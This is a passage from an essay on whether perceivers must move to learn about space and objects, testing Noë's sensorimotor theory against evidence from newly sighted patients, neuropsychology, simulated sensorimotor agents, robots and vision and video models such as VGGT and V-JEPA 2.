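The patients looked at simple pictures and said how many objects they saw. They had no trouble with separate shapes. When two outlined squares overlapped, they reported three objects, because they counted the overlapping patch as an object. When they looked at a shaded picture of a cube, they saw a separate object for each visible face. All three knew the shapes by touch, so years of handling solid things had not made a picture of a cube look like one solid thing to them. Noë is right that knowing solid things through active touch doesn't automatically let someone see them. But a picture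 doesn't change as a real cube would when the viewer moves, so we can't know from this test how a cube on a table looked to them.

When the two shapes slid smoothly in different directions while still overlapping, the patients' success rate rose from near zero to about 75% (MIT News, 2009). Movement also let S.K. pick out shapes from a cluttered background, which he couldn't do at all when they were still. In still pictures, the patients were better at recognising things that tend to move in everyday life.

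The experiment suggests that motion in the input matters more than motion by the perceiver. If one square slides left and another slides right, every edge that moves left belongs to the first square. A viewer needs to detect only that the two sets of edges move differently. The viewer doesn't need to know how their own eyes are moving, because an eye movement shifts both squares by the same amount. Moving the head wouldn't have helped either, since both squares were on one flat display. Moving the head does help with real objects, but the effect can be small. If you look at a cup 40 cm away with a book 2 cm behind it and move your head 5 cm to the side, the cup shifts against the book by only about a third of a degree. Picking up the cup moves it much further. The infants who rode in a moving chair past a stationary rod also got no help from their own motion, whereas infants who sat still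 and watched the rod move saw it as one object.

Before the tests, the patients had all had between two weeks and three months to look and walk around with their new sight, but their own movement had not taught them to see whole shapes. Over the following 10 to 18 months they learned to separate many still objects too. Sinha thinks people first group things by how they move, then notice that parts that move together also tend to share a colour or line up with each other, and eventually use colour and alignment without movement. If he is right, this kind of learning depends largely on the movement of objects, as the varied-views claim allows. The study shows that moving objects are enough to reveal whole shapes to someone who can barely see them otherwise. But the patients were moving about during all those months and there was no comparison group that only watched, so the study doesn't rule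 out that a person's own movement contributes to later learning.

A more recent Prakash study offers Noë some support. MIT reports that babies do not seem to distinguish human from animal movement until about five months after birth, yet newly sighted patients immediately recognised a human walking, though they could not do the same for animals. One suggestion, in MIT News (2022), is that the patients draw on knowledge of their own bodily movements, since they have spent their lives walking as people do and have no such knowledge of how a dog walks. But they had also heard other people's footsteps and held other people's arms, so they had other ways to learn the rhythm of a human walk. Even if the suggestion is right, the patients are using knowledge of how bodies move, whereas the know-how claim concerns how a person's own movements change what that person sees.

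### Seeing and reaching

Brain damage can impair seeing an object but not reaching for it, or the reverse, depending on where the damage occurs. Visual signals follow two main routes from the first visual area of the cortex. The dorsal stream runs up to the back of the parietal lobe, near the top of the head, and the ventral stream runs down to the temporal lobe, near the ears. The neuropsychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale argue that the dorsal stream controls visually guided movement and the ventral stream supports conscious sight.

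Their best-known patient, D.F., could not see the sizes of blocks. When they asked her to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, her answers bore no relation to the real width and varied a lot from one attempt to the next. But when she reached out to pick up a block, she opened her finger and thumb by the right amount well before her hand arrived, just as other people do. She used the same finger and thumb in both tasks, so poor hand control can't explain why she failed the first. People with optic ataxia, which follows damage to the parietal lobe, have roughly the opposite problem. They can say where an object is and which way it is turned, but they reach to the wrong place and don't shape their hand to fit it.

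Patients with optic ataxia are a serious problem for the view that seeing consists in being able to act on what one sees. Noë answers that he ties seeing to the sensory effects of movement, not to the guidance of action. Such a patient may reach for a box and miss it, yet still see it as solid and know that stepping to the right will bring its side into view.

Noë answers that the trouble people with optic ataxia have in reaching doesn't show that they lack sensorimotor knowledge. This protects his claim that seeing requires such knowledge, but he still needs some evidence that they have it. D.F., by contrast, couldn't see shapes, but she could walk around, look at things and use her eyes to guide her hands, so one might expect her to have known a good deal about how her view changed as she moved. If she did, that knowledge isn't enough for seeing shape. Noë can accept this, because he claims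 only that the knowledge is necessary. He could instead say that she had lost the part of it that concerns shape, but then he would need evidence of the loss besides her inability to see shapes.

In Wexler's experiments, head movements changed the slant that healthy viewers saw in moving dots. Similar experiments could test whether people with optic ataxia, who can't reach accurately, have the sensorimotor knowledge that Noë's theory requires. If they also saw the slant that fits their own movement, they would have that knowledge. If they didn't, yet saw ordinary objects as solid, the result would count against his claim about what seeing requires.

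## Simulated agents and robots that learn from their own movement

It is hard to tell whether a patient has sensorimotor knowledge, partly because Noë describes that knowledge only in general terms. Anyone who builds an agent has to be more exact about what it stores and how it learns. Since the early 2000s, O'Regan has worked with roboticists and mathematicians on a strict version of the problem, in which an agent starts knowing nothing about its body or the world and can only send commands and receive signals. Such agents have learned a lot about space by moving but very little about objects.

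### Changes you can undo

The idea behind this work comes from Poincaré, whose account of movement Piaget also used. If a red ball moves a metre away from you, you can walk a metre after it and it will look as it did before. If the ball turns blue, moving won't make it look red again. Poincaré called changes that we can cancel by moving "compensable", and thought that we learn about space through them.

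Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering space*, explain how an agent with no idea of space could identify spatial changes. A camera image depends on the colours of things as well as their positions, so no single image is purely spatial. The agent can tell only whether it was sending a command when its signals changed, but it can notice that some changes happen both with and without a command. A ball looks smaller when either the ball or the agent moves away, but a command to move never changes the ball's colour.

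Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is there something out there?*, turned this into a calculation. Let *p* be the number of independent ways in which the signals vary when only the body moves, *e* the number when only the surroundings change, and *b* the number when both do. The number of independent compensable changes is then

*d* = *p* + *e* − *b*

Adding *p* and *e* counts twice any change that both the body and the surroundings can produce, and *b* counts it once, so subtracting *b* leaves only these shared changes. The calculation uses only signals that the surroundings can affect. In the Neurorobotics Project's reimplementation of the method, *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, the algorithm finds the other signals, such as the felt position of a joint, by sending no commands and checking which signals stay the same while the surroundings change. It then discards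 them.

In a simple example, an agent slides along a straight rail, carrying two light sensors a metre apart. A lamp one metre to the side of the rail can slide parallel to it and change in brightness. The lamp starts one metre further along than the front sensor and two metres further along than the rear one. Light weakens with the square of distance, so if the lamp's brightness is 100, the front sensor reads 100/(1² + 1²) = 50 and the rear one 100/(1² + 2²) = 20.

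| Small change | Front sensor | Rear sensor |
|---|---|---|
| The agent slides 1 cm towards the lamp | +0.50 | +0.16 |
| The lamp slides 1 cm towards the agent | +0.50 | +0.16 |
| The lamp becomes 1% brighter | +0.50 | +0.20 |

By moving, the agent can change its readings only in the proportion 0.50 to 0.16, so *p* = 1. The lamp can change them in that proportion and also in the proportion 0.50 to 0.20, so *e* = 2. Changing both together adds no further independent kind of change, so *b* = 2. Therefore *d* = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, which is the dimension of the rail. The agent has separated the effects of sliding from those of brightening without a description of either.

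An agent with only the front sensor would also get *d* = 1, but only by luck, as *p*, *e* and *b* would all be 1. It could not distinguish an approaching lamp from a brightening one. The method therefore needs sensors rich enough that each small change in the surroundings affects the signals differently.

### The virtual rat

Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, applied a more robust version of the method to a simulated rat's head with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers, in a world of nine small lamps. They scrambled the head's 90 sensory signals into 300 numbers, and scrambled its controls too, so the algorithm had no information about which number came from an eye or which command moved the head.

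The head had 16 controls, but the pupil and eyelid of each eye only changed how much light came in, so the algorithm found *p* = 14. Nine lamps that can each move in three directions give *e* = 27. With everything moving, the algorithm found *b* = 35. The result, 14 + 27 − 35 = 6, is right for ordinary space, where a rigid object can move in three directions and turn about three axes. The algorithm also found six commands that moved the whole head rigidly, whereas random commands had made the eyes and eyelids twitch.

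The number *d* counts the kinds of change an agent can undo, and these aren't always spatial. Suppose the agent on the rail could also narrow a shutter over both its sensors. Narrowing the shutter would cancel a brightening of the lamp, so *p* and *d* would both rise to 2, although the rail still has one dimension. The rat avoided this problem because its lamps never changed in brightness. In the Neurorobotics Project's *Organism #2*, a simulated creature with ten joints and four eyes, the lamps do vary, but the pupils adjust by reflex and the creature can't control them. Laflaquière and colleagues say that their argument holds for the kinds of movement that animals and robots usually have. But people can squint, so an account of how we learn about space needs another way to distinguish squinting from walking.

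The method also fails when movements are large. As the agent on the rail starts towards the lamp, its front reading rises about three times as fast as its rear one. When the front sensor is level with the lamp, its reading has stopped rising but the rear one is still rising. Plotted against each other, the readings from a long slide therefore form a curve, and a method based on straight directions may count two dimensions instead of one.

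In *Space Dimension Perception from the Multimodal Sensorimotor Flow*, Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues found the correct number of dimensions for a simulated agent with eyes and ears (*p* = 9, *e* = 6, *b* = 12, so *d* = 3). They then put microphones in the ears of a dummy head and turned it on a mechanical neck near a steady noise. Tilting the head should have given one dimension, but they measured two and attributed the error to the size of the movements.

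### Learning what a displacement is

An agent could know that space has three dimensions without being able to tell that a lamp has moved to the left. In *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (2016), Alexander Terekhov and O'Regan show how an agent could learn what a displacement is.

Their simplest agent has one light sensor, which a muscle slides back and forth inside its body. The agent can measure the tension in the muscle but not the sensor's position. Suppose that at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 the tension is 1, 4, 9 and 16. The agent scans the scene and records the light at each tension. Then the scene shifts one position to the right. When the agent scans again, the light it recorded at tension 1 appears at 4, the light from 4 appears at 9, and the light from 9 appears at 16. The list "1 to 4, 4 to 9, 9 to 16" is the same whatever the scene contains, so it can stand for "one step to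 the right", although the agent has no measure of distance and its readings are unevenly spaced.

Terekhov and O'Regan then simulated an agent with nine light sensors on a patch that slid about in two dimensions. It learned 8,281 such lists, one for each displacement on a 91-by-91 grid. After seeing a ring of lamps move, it could recognise the same movement in a square, a triangle or a star. It could also tell whether a ring had stretched while the agent was moving. In trials where the scene changed shape as well as shifting, the agent found less than 3% as many matches, so it could have learned to ignore such changes.

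What the agent treats as spatial depends on how it can move. The patch could slide but not turn, so this agent treated position as spatial but not orientation. Terekhov and O'Regan also describe an agent that lives in a world of sounds and learns "displacements" in pitch. They suggest that physical space may not exist and that our brains may have invented it to simplify their signals. The simulations don't support that claim, because the programmers gave each world something to move along, either places or pitches. They do show that an agent can get a usable notion of displacement from the changes it can cancel.

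They also call the agent's own actions "crucial" for acquiring the notion of space. But their method needs a record that pairs each light reading with the simultaneous muscle reading, and a second agent with an identical body could use that record to work out the same 8,281 lists without moving. The learner needs to know how its sensor moved, but it doesn't have to make the movements itself. Similarly, some people in the prism experiments adapted without moving once they had a clear sign of the mismatch. So the method is no evidence for the movement-history claim, though it needs more than the varied-views claim requires, because it couldn't use the views without the muscle readings.

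Storing a separate list for every displacement would be hard to scale up. Terekhov and O'Regan assume that the agent has enough memory. With 91 steps for each of the six ways a rigid object can move, the agent would need about 570 billion lists.

### A map from predicting the next view

A neural network can find a compact code instead of storing lists. In *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (2019), Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz trained a network on the experience of a simulated arm that carried a small camera around a room full of objects. The network had to predict the next image from the current image, the current settings of the arm's three joints and the settings the arm would have next. It was not given the camera's position, and it had to compress each group of joint settings into three numbers before predicting the image. The researchers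 then checked whether those three numbers formed a map of the camera's positions.

They ran this 50 times for each of three kinds of experience, and did the same in a simpler grid world.

| What happened during learning | What the three numbers captured |
|---|---|
| The room moved between the current image and the next | In the grid world, nothing reliable; in the room, a rough idea of which positions were neighbours |
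| The room never moved | Which camera positions were neighbours |
| The room stayed still during each prediction but moved between predictions | Which positions were neighbours and how far apart they were, relative to each other |

Movements of the room help the network represent distance, for a reason that goes back to Poincaré. One change of the joints might take the camera from a view of the window to a view of the door. After the room shifts, a quite different change of the joints takes the camera from the first view to the second. The network can predict both results with a single rule if it codes the two changes as steps of the same length in the same direction. If the room never moved, coding them alike would not help it predict.

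This is the clearest demonstration that sensorimotor knowledge can arise just from trying to predict the next sensation, with no built-in concept of space. But here too the joint settings were random, so the network could have learned as much from a recording of another arm.

The space the network learned was also limited. The camera moved in a flat plane and always faced the same way, and the map showed only the camera's position relative to the arm's base. In some unchanging rooms, the network gave similar codes to positions that were far apart because the views from them looked alike.

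### Why objects are harder

Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal suggested that our ideas of objects and their attributes might also come from the brain's effort to explain how its inputs depend on its outputs. But their procedure finds only the dimension of space, and Philipona and colleagues describe extracting objects as the "ultimate goal". Sixteen years later, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz left the positions of external objects to future work.

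The counting method shows part of the difficulty, because it assumes that every small change in the surroundings affects the signals, which is false once a ball has rolled behind a sofa. Suppose something hides one of the rat's nine lamps. The lamp's position no longer affects what the rat senses, so *e* falls from 27 to 24 and *b* from 35 to 32, and *d* is still 14 + 24 − 32 = 6. The rat's idea of space is unaffected, but the three numbers would be the same if the lamp had been smashed. To tell the two cases apart by reversible occlusion, the rat would have to remember the lamp, and the method doesn't store information about particular objects.

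The method might do better with objects that are in view. Suppose someone fixes four of the rat's lamps to a board. The four lamps can then move only together, in six ways, instead of separately in twelve, so *e* falls from 27 to 21. The rat could notice this without moving, because *e* is measured while its body is still. This fits the infants who saw a rod as one thing when its visible ends moved together, and the newly sighted patients who could pick out overlapping shapes once the shapes moved. The agent learns about the space that things share from its own movement, but it can learn which lamps belong together from how the lamps move.

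Moving can help a viewer separate one surface from another. Pak describes an algorithm by Doris Tsao and her colleagues that uses the breaks that appear at the edges of surfaces as the viewer moves. In later experiments, humans, macaques and lemurs used these breaks to separate objects, while treeshrews and rats relied on texture. Finding where one visible surface stops and another starts is a useful step towards seeing whole objects, but the algorithm doesn't infer their hidden backs.

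### From a law to a loop

The agents described so far learn how their signals depend on their movements, but they don't use what they learn to decide what to do. Yet Noë describes sensorimotor knowledge as a skill. Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies*, argue that people use the term "sensorimotor contingency" for four different things, and they define each in terms of how agent and surroundings change together over time. Looking at a tomato involves all four:

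- The *sensorimotor environment* is every way in which the view would change with movement, whatever the viewer decides to do. It includes the view from under the table.
- The *sensorimotor habitat* is the set of paths a viewer actually takes once what they see affects how they move. Few people's habitat includes the view from under the table.
- A *sensorimotor coordination* is a reliable pattern within that habitat that does some job, such as leaning over to check the tomato for bruises.
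- A *sensorimotor strategy*, as Pak summarises it, is a set of such coordinations.

This distinction helps separate the versions of the movement requirement. When Noë says that paralysed people understand what movement would do, he is talking about the sensorimotor environment, which a person can know about without moving. The claim that a perceiver must be moving at the time is about the habitat, because it requires an active loop between moving and sensing. Philipona's rat and the arm in Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's study learned only about their sensorimotor environments, and what they learned arguably falls short of a skill.

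Pak gives a simple mathematical version. A vector, or list of numbers, represents what the agent senses, and each action is a matrix that turns this vector into the next one. If you turn your head left and then back by the same amount, the second matrix cancels the first and you get the original view. Pak notes that real senses aren't linear like this, and that in the current theory only the agent's own actions can change what it senses. Researchers are still working on surroundings that change by themselves. The simple form of the theory can't represent a rolling ball, which is the standard example for object permanence.

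By 2011 Maye and Engel had robot controllers that used contingencies to guide action. Their model records how likely each sensory reading is after a given run of recent actions and readings. It chooses the next action using these probabilities and a measure of how good each outcome is. In simulation, an agent with this controller began to follow an object, and Maye and Engel also tried the model on object perception in a real robot. In this approach, an object is a characteristic pattern of responses to the robot's actions, which is close to O'Regan and Noë's account of shape. However, the number of possible runs grows very quickly with their length. With five actions and ten distinguishable readings, there are 50 combinations at each step and 6.25 million possible runs of four steps.

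### A robot that looks for surprises

Recent systems use neural networks to learn such regularities without listing them, and some choose their own movements. *Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, October 2026) describes DySCOVER, a curiosity-driven exploration method for simulated robot arms. One network compresses each camera image into a short code and tries to rebuild the image from it. A second predicts the next code from the current one and the robot's action. A third chooses the actions and is rewarded only for the other two networks' errors, so the robot seeks out images it can't yet rebuild and actions whose results it can't yet predict.

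Rewarding every prediction error would encourage the robot to move wildly, since big movements are hard to predict. Zarifis and colleagues therefore compare each error with the error they would expect in that situation, and reward the logarithm of the ratio. The reward is about 0.69 when the error is twice as large as expected, and zero when it is as large as expected.

The robot first practises with no objects present, so every change it sees comes from its own body. Objects appear only after ten million steps. On a separate set of 3,000 images of the arm, it rebuilt the images with 14.5% less error than a robot rewarded only for unfamiliar images, and it reached that robot's final error level in about four million steps. A robot that moved at random did worse than either. With a second type of arm, the improvement was 9.5%.

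After a further million steps with objects, the robot's errors on the parts of images showing objects were 17% lower than the other robot's. In each cycle of 4,000 steps, it also pushed objects more than 5 cm on 5.5 occasions, compared with 4.6, and the furthest any object moved was 17.9 cm on average, compared with 12.2 cm. Part of this advantage might have come from starting with a better vision network, but when Zarifis and colleagues gave the other robot the same network at the start of this stage, it still did about 5% worse.

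This robot comes closer than the earlier agents to what Noë means by exploration. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) argue that AI should take more from enactive theories. They argue that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its own actions, already has some of the right structure, and they contrast it with supervised learning from data that people collected and labelled.

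However, the part of DySCOVER that learns to see receives only stored images, with no information about what the robot did. The errors of the network that predicts the effects of actions don't alter it either. The robot's actions affect it only by determining which images it gets, so a vision network in a robot that never moved should learn just as much from the same images. Action is thus a cause of better vision here, and Zarifis and colleagues make no stronger claim. The result fits the varied-views claim, with the addition that a curious agent finds more useful views than a random one.

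In Zarifis and colleagues' experiment, the camera never moved, so the robot could see another side of an object only by turning it. They measured how accurately the robot rebuilt images, including some in which its arm partly hid an object. They didn't test whether it expected an object to have a back or to persist when out of sight, and they list discovering separate objects as future work. The 17% lower error may mean only that the robot had seen the objects in more positions.

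### A robot that learned to count

*Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi, April 2026) presents what looks like a strong argument for learning by moving. A robot arm with a camera on its wrist visited up to ten balls one after another. A network received the images and the angles of two of the arm's joints, and learned to output the number of balls and predict the joint angles. Other networks received only the images. Some networks had first learned to recognise objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

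| Share of the training data | Images and joints, pretrained | Same, with joint data shuffled | Images only, pretrained | Images only, not pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.8% | 96.6% | 60.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 91.6% | 97.6% |

With a tenth of the data, the network with joint angles counted correctly 96.8% of the time, while its image-only counterpart did so 60.6% of the time. Pretraining hurt the image-only networks, so the fairer comparison is with the image-only network that wasn't pretrained, which scored 75.4%. With all the data, the gap shrinks to 2.4 points.

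The third column matters most for Noë's theory. Shangguan and colleagues swapped the joint data between training examples, so that the movements no longer matched the images. The network became much worse at predicting joint angles, but it counted as well as before. The shuffling had destroyed the sensorimotor contingencies, so learning how movement changes the view was not what helped the network to count. Shangguan and colleagues conclude that having to predict movements acts as a "structural prior", meaning that it steers the network towards orderly internal codes, whatever the movements are.

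Memory may be a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. The network with joint data processed the images in order and kept a running memory of them, as counting requires. One image-only network processed single images, and the other averaged its images together, which loses their order. Testing a network with the same memory but no joint data would show how much the movements added.

The arm also followed a fixed routine while the network learned from recordings, so, unlike DySCOVER, this robot didn't learn by choosing its movements. Shangguan and colleagues tested one type of robot, on numbers up to ten. The network had to count balls it had seen, which it could do without recognising a ball from another side or keeping track of one that had gone out of view.

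## Vision models trained on images and video they did not collect

Like the counting robot's network, most large vision models learn from recordings, in this case photographs and videos that other people took. Such a model has never moved or changed what it sees. If it can still judge the shapes of objects or keep track of hidden ones, a learner doesn't have to move itself to acquire those abilities. A failure is harder to interpret, because the cause may be the images or the training method rather than the lack of movement.

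### Telling shapes apart from different angles

Bonnen and colleagues tested people and several vision models on the same task, which was to pick the odd one out of three pictures. Two pictures showed one object from different angles, and the third showed a different object. Some objects were everyday ones such as chairs and lamps, while others were abstract computer-generated shapes, so knowing what an object was didn't always help. More than 300 people took part online, in about 25,000 trials.

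The best model was VGGT, a large neural network with no built-in rules of geometry or notion of an object. Its developers trained it on sets of pictures taken from different places in the same scene. For each set, the network had to estimate each camera's position and its distance from the surface at each pixel.

VGGT also reports how confident it is in each estimate of depth. Suppose an estimate is wrong by an amount *e* and the network reports a confidence *c*. Leaving out a second term that compares the slopes of surfaces, the training penalty for that pixel is

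*ce* − *α* log *c*

where *α* is a positive constant. High confidence makes an error expensive, and low confidence costs something by itself. The penalty is smallest when *c* = *α*/*e*, so the network learns to be less confident where it is likely to be more wrong. If *α* is 0.2, the best confidence is 2 when the error is 0.1 and 0.5 when the error is 0.4.

Bonnen and colleagues used VGGT's confidence to pick the odd one out without training the model on the test. They gave it the pictures two at a time, expecting its confidence to be higher when points in one picture matched points in the other. If the confidence is 0.9 for pictures A and A′, 0.4 for A and B, and 0.3 for A′ and B, then B has the lowest average, 0.35, and counts as the odd one out.

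On a scale where guessing scores zero and a perfect performance 100%, VGGT scored 83.0% and people 78.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. DINOv2, which learned from unrelated single images, scored 28.5%. The task was a choice among three pictures, so these scores correspond to about 89%, 86% and 52% correct. The trials that were hard for VGGT were also hard for people, who were right 63.0% of the time where VGGT's confidence was lowest and 92.5% of the time where it was highest.

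DINOv2 is also the first stage of VGGT, so the later layers, which learned from many views of each scene, must account for the improvement. But some of VGGT's advantage may come from processing two pictures together, whereas Bonnen and colleagues compared DINOv2's codes for separate pictures.

VGGT therefore counts against Noë's remark that only self-movement lets a perceiver learn how appearances depend on viewpoint. A camera moved around each scene in the training data, but the model itself did not move. The results fit Noë's know-how claim better. To work out where the cameras had been, VGGT had to learn how a change of place changes the view, which is a large part of what Noë thinks a perceiver grasps. The model that lacked this training did badly.

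The result supports the varied-views claim only if the views come with information about camera position and depth. VGGT was given the correct values in training, but a baby in a pushchair is not. Bonnen and colleagues compare this information with what people learn from having two eyes and sensing their own movement, but acknowledge that the match is imperfect because VGGT's positions are in coordinates fixed to the scene, not relative to a moving self. Terekhov and O'Regan's simulated agent similarly needed a record of its muscle tension as well as its light readings. Varied views with positions are not always enough either, since three other networks with multi-view training did worse than people.

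The test also does not show that VGGT represents objects as having backs. VGGT gives each pixel one depth, that of the nearest visible surface, so its output describes only the fronts of objects. Two pictures can be matched only where they show some of the same surface. The result concerns recognising a shape from another angle, as Wood's chicks did, and leaves open whether VGGT performs volumetric completion.

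### Which views a learner needs

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, varied the views and kept the learner the same. As in their earlier work, they trained networks on what a simulated agent recorded in a virtual copy of the chicks' chamber, here 80,000 images of a single turning object. They tested the networks on 16 objects, four shapes in each of four colours. Before training, the networks grouped the objects by colour. Afterwards, all but the smallest grouped them by shape.

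The networks failed when Pandey and colleagues shuffled the images, and mostly failed when the agent kept its head still or jumped from place to place instead of moving smoothly. One medium-sized network learned shape from recordings in which the agent's distance from the object never changed, so the researchers trained ten more like it. Four of the ten succeeded, compared with nine of ten trained on the full recordings. With samples this small, chance would produce a gap that wide about 6% of the time.

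Pandey and colleagues present this as a lesson about embodiment, since an animal that moves automatically gets varied, connected views. That is a good reason for an animal to move, but here too the networks themselves did not move, and the agent chose its positions at random. So the experiment supports the varied-views claim, provided the views follow one another continuously, a condition Wood's experiments with chicks had already suggested.

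How much variety a learner needs also depends on what it starts with. Convolutional networks, whose design assumes that nearby parts of an image belong together, learned to group by shape in every condition except with shuffled images. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* reports that convolutional networks, like transformers, can learn to recognise objects across views in the chicks' surroundings. The design of the eye may matter too. Trained on video from head-mounted cameras worn by adults, Pandey and colleagues' networks learned shape only if some of the images had altered or missing colour, or if an artificial retina limited colour to the centre of the view, as ours roughly does.

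Unlike the agent in the chamber, toddlers don't move at random. In *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2024) used head-camera video and eye tracking from 38 toddlers who each played with the same 24 toys. From each frame they cut out a patch 14 degrees wide, centred on where the toddler was looking, and trained a network on the sequence of patches. For comparison, they cut patches from the middle of the frame or from random places. They then used labels to train a simple classifier to identify the toys from the network's codes.

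The classifier was right 86.3% of the time after training on the toddlers' own gaze, 83.8% with the middle of the frame and 73.6% with random gaze. Random gaze does badly because this network, like Pandey and colleagues', learns from closeness in time, which helps only if successive patches tend to show the same toy. Toddlers look for a long time at a toy they are holding, and often turn it as they look.

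Most of the benefit came from where the toddlers pointed their heads, and their true eye movements added only 2.5 percentage points. As with DySCOVER, the network made no choices itself, so movement helped only by determining which images it received.

### What a video model predicts for a hidden ball

Still pictures can't test object permanence, so Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, turned to V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. Its encoder turns the visible parts of a video into numerical codes. Its predictor then estimates the codes for the parts that the training procedure has hidden. Xie and Alanwar left the released model unchanged and tested it as follows:

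1. They made a short video of a ball moving along a row, with a strip of the picture covering the rest of its path. At a certain moment the ball either carries on or vanishes, so there are two versions, which differ only inside the strip.
2. They gave the encoder the video without the strip from that moment on, so nothing it received showed which version was true.
3. The predictor filled in codes for the strip.
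4. They also ran the encoder on both full versions, which gave them the codes for a strip with a ball in it and for an empty one.
5. For each 0.27 seconds, they checked which of the two the predictor's codes were closer to.

They repeated this for 60 scenes. Of the three sizes of V-JEPA 2, ViT-H scored highest on the standard physics tests. Its prediction was closer to the ball being there in 92% of scenes just after the ball disappeared, but in none 0.27 seconds later. The other two sizes fell to 0% and 17%. Results were better when the ball had stopped before it went out of sight, but from half a second on, even ViT-H's prediction favoured the ball's presence in only 41% of scenes on average. Copying the codes from the last visible moment would have given 97% or more.

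The codes keep some trace of the ball. On a scale where 0 is the empty strip and 1 is the strip with the ball, ViT-H's prediction was 0.43 after half a second, compared with 0.14 when there had never been a ball. The trace was too weak to bring the prediction closer to the strip with the ball than to the empty strip.

The encoder's codes contain much more. In every scene, a simple classifier could tell from them whether a ball was present. When a box closed over the ball and moved away, the codes for the outside of the box still showed what was in it 91% to 100% of the time, for three and a half seconds. The predictor barely used this information. When a box had been closed for half a second, the same kind of classifier found the ball in the predictor's output in 2% of scenes. Xie and Alanwar point out that the encoder processes the whole clip at once, so its codes aren't a memory that would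 outlast the clip.

They suspect that the predictor fills a gap mainly from what surrounds it at the same moment, which here is plain background. When they let the ball reappear at the end of the clip, only the prediction for the moment just before its return changed. When they hid 90% of the rest of the picture, as V-JEPA 2's developers do in training, ViT-H kept the moving ball in its predictions for 1.1 seconds, but the other two model sizes still lost it. These results are consistent with the explanation but don't establish it.

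### More video, different expectations

Xie and Alanwar improved V-JEPA 2 by having it watch more video. This counts against the explanation, which a defender of the movement-history claim might offer, that the model fails because it has only ever watched. They gave one version 16,000 further training steps on natural video, hiding parts of the picture in the usual way. Its predictions then included a moving ball for between 1.1 and 1.6 seconds after it went out of sight. The longest time came from training on a small set of clips like those on the internet, and the shorter times came from training on film of people and robots handling things. The training didn't help much with stationary balls.

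What the model learned depended on which parts of the videos were hidden during training. When the mixture included gaps that opened partway through a clip, the model mostly predicted that a hidden ball would stay where it was last visible, even if it had been moving. So a passive learner's predictions about hidden things depend on both the videos it gets and the parts it has to fill in.

Before 3,000 steps of training on artificial scenes, the model's prediction favoured the ball being in the box in at most 17% of the scenes where it was there. After training, it did so in all of them, for as long as 2.9 seconds, and almost never when the box had been empty. With natural backgrounds, the prediction favoured the ball being in the box in 85% to 97% of scenes where it was there.

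This training taught the model to assume that hidden objects are still there more than it taught the model to keep track of them. When a ball was hidden behind a strip, the model kept predicting the ball for 1.6 seconds even when the end of the clip showed that it had gone. Xie and Alanwar also trained and tested the model on scenes from the same software. When they trained ViT-H on scenes where everything jumped to a random place in each frame, so that no object persisted, its predictions for a hidden ball still improved. Part of any gain on this test may therefore come from familiarity with the software's images.

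Other kinds of video model have related gaps. NVIDIA trained Cosmos-Predict1 to predict the next piece of a video. After one second, the model assigned a ball in a stationary box a higher probability than a comparison scene would explain in 97% of cases. When the box was moving, it did so in only 53% of cases, which is about chance. Sensorimotor knowledge would not help here, since the viewer never moves.

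### A benchmark that did not follow the hidden ball

Before this work, there was reason to think that V-JEPA 2 understood hidden objects. IntPhys, a standard test, pairs possible videos with impossible ones, such as one where an object vanishes behind a screen. A model passes an item if its prediction error is higher for the impossible video, much as a baby looks longer at an event that shouldn't happen. The ViT-H version of V-JEPA 2 passed 84.2% of items, but it lost track of a moving ball within 0.3 seconds on Xie and Alanwar's test.

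The container training raised the IntPhys score to 93.3%, which looks like evidence that learning about containers helps. Xie and Alanwar therefore tried training on the same kind of scenes without the step that made the model fill in the inside of the box:

| What ViT-H's extra training showed | IntPhys score | Scenes where the prediction favoured a moving ball 1.07 s after it was hidden |
|---|---|---|
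| No extra training | 84.2% | 3% |
| Objects that moved normally | 94.3% | 88% |
| Objects that never moved | 93.8% | 18% |
| Objects that jumped at random in every frame | 88.7% | 58% |

Training with still objects raised the IntPhys score almost as much as training with moving ones, but left the model poor at following a hidden moving ball. Even training with random jumping raised the score by 4.5 points, so nearly half of the gain may come from familiarity with artificial scenes. None of the three kinds of training taught the model to expect a ball in a closed box. Averaging the errors differently changed the ranking of the three.

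IntPhys adds up a model's errors over whole stretches of video, so a model can score higher by predicting something other than the hidden object. Improving a model's predictions about a hidden object can also lower its score. In another experiment, Xie and Alanwar trained ViT-H on film of real hands closing over a coin. On clips of people who were not in the training film, its predictions distinguished a hand that held a coin from one that had held it and from one that never had. There were only four such clips. The model's IntPhys score fell to about 30%, worse than guessing.

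### Training video generators

Zhang and colleagues built WROP, a set of 150 small programs that each animate many versions of one kind of event. Ninety of them concern hidden objects, such as balls rolling through a tunnel, and sixty concern solidity, such as a ball meeting a hole that is too small for it. The programs produced 1.5 million training clips and a 300-question test. In each question, a model gets the first half of a clip and a written description and has to generate the second half, which shows what it predicts will happen.

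Twenty people compared videos from 14 models in pairs, without knowing which model had made each one. Zhang and colleagues turned the results into chess-style ratings. Their own model, PWM-WROP, made by training an existing NVIDIA model on the WROP clips, came third with 1,680, behind two commercial models tied on 1,724. The next best model that continues a given clip, Grok Imagine, had 1,457, a gap that implies people would prefer PWM-WROP's video about 78% of the time.

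In one test, a ball sits under the front cup of three identical cups on a turntable, which then makes a half turn. PWM-WROP showed the cup now at the back being lifted, with the ball under it. The commercial model Seedance 2.5 turned the table correctly but showed the cup now at the front being lifted, with the ball where it had been at the start. Babies make a similar mistake in Piaget's test with two cloths.

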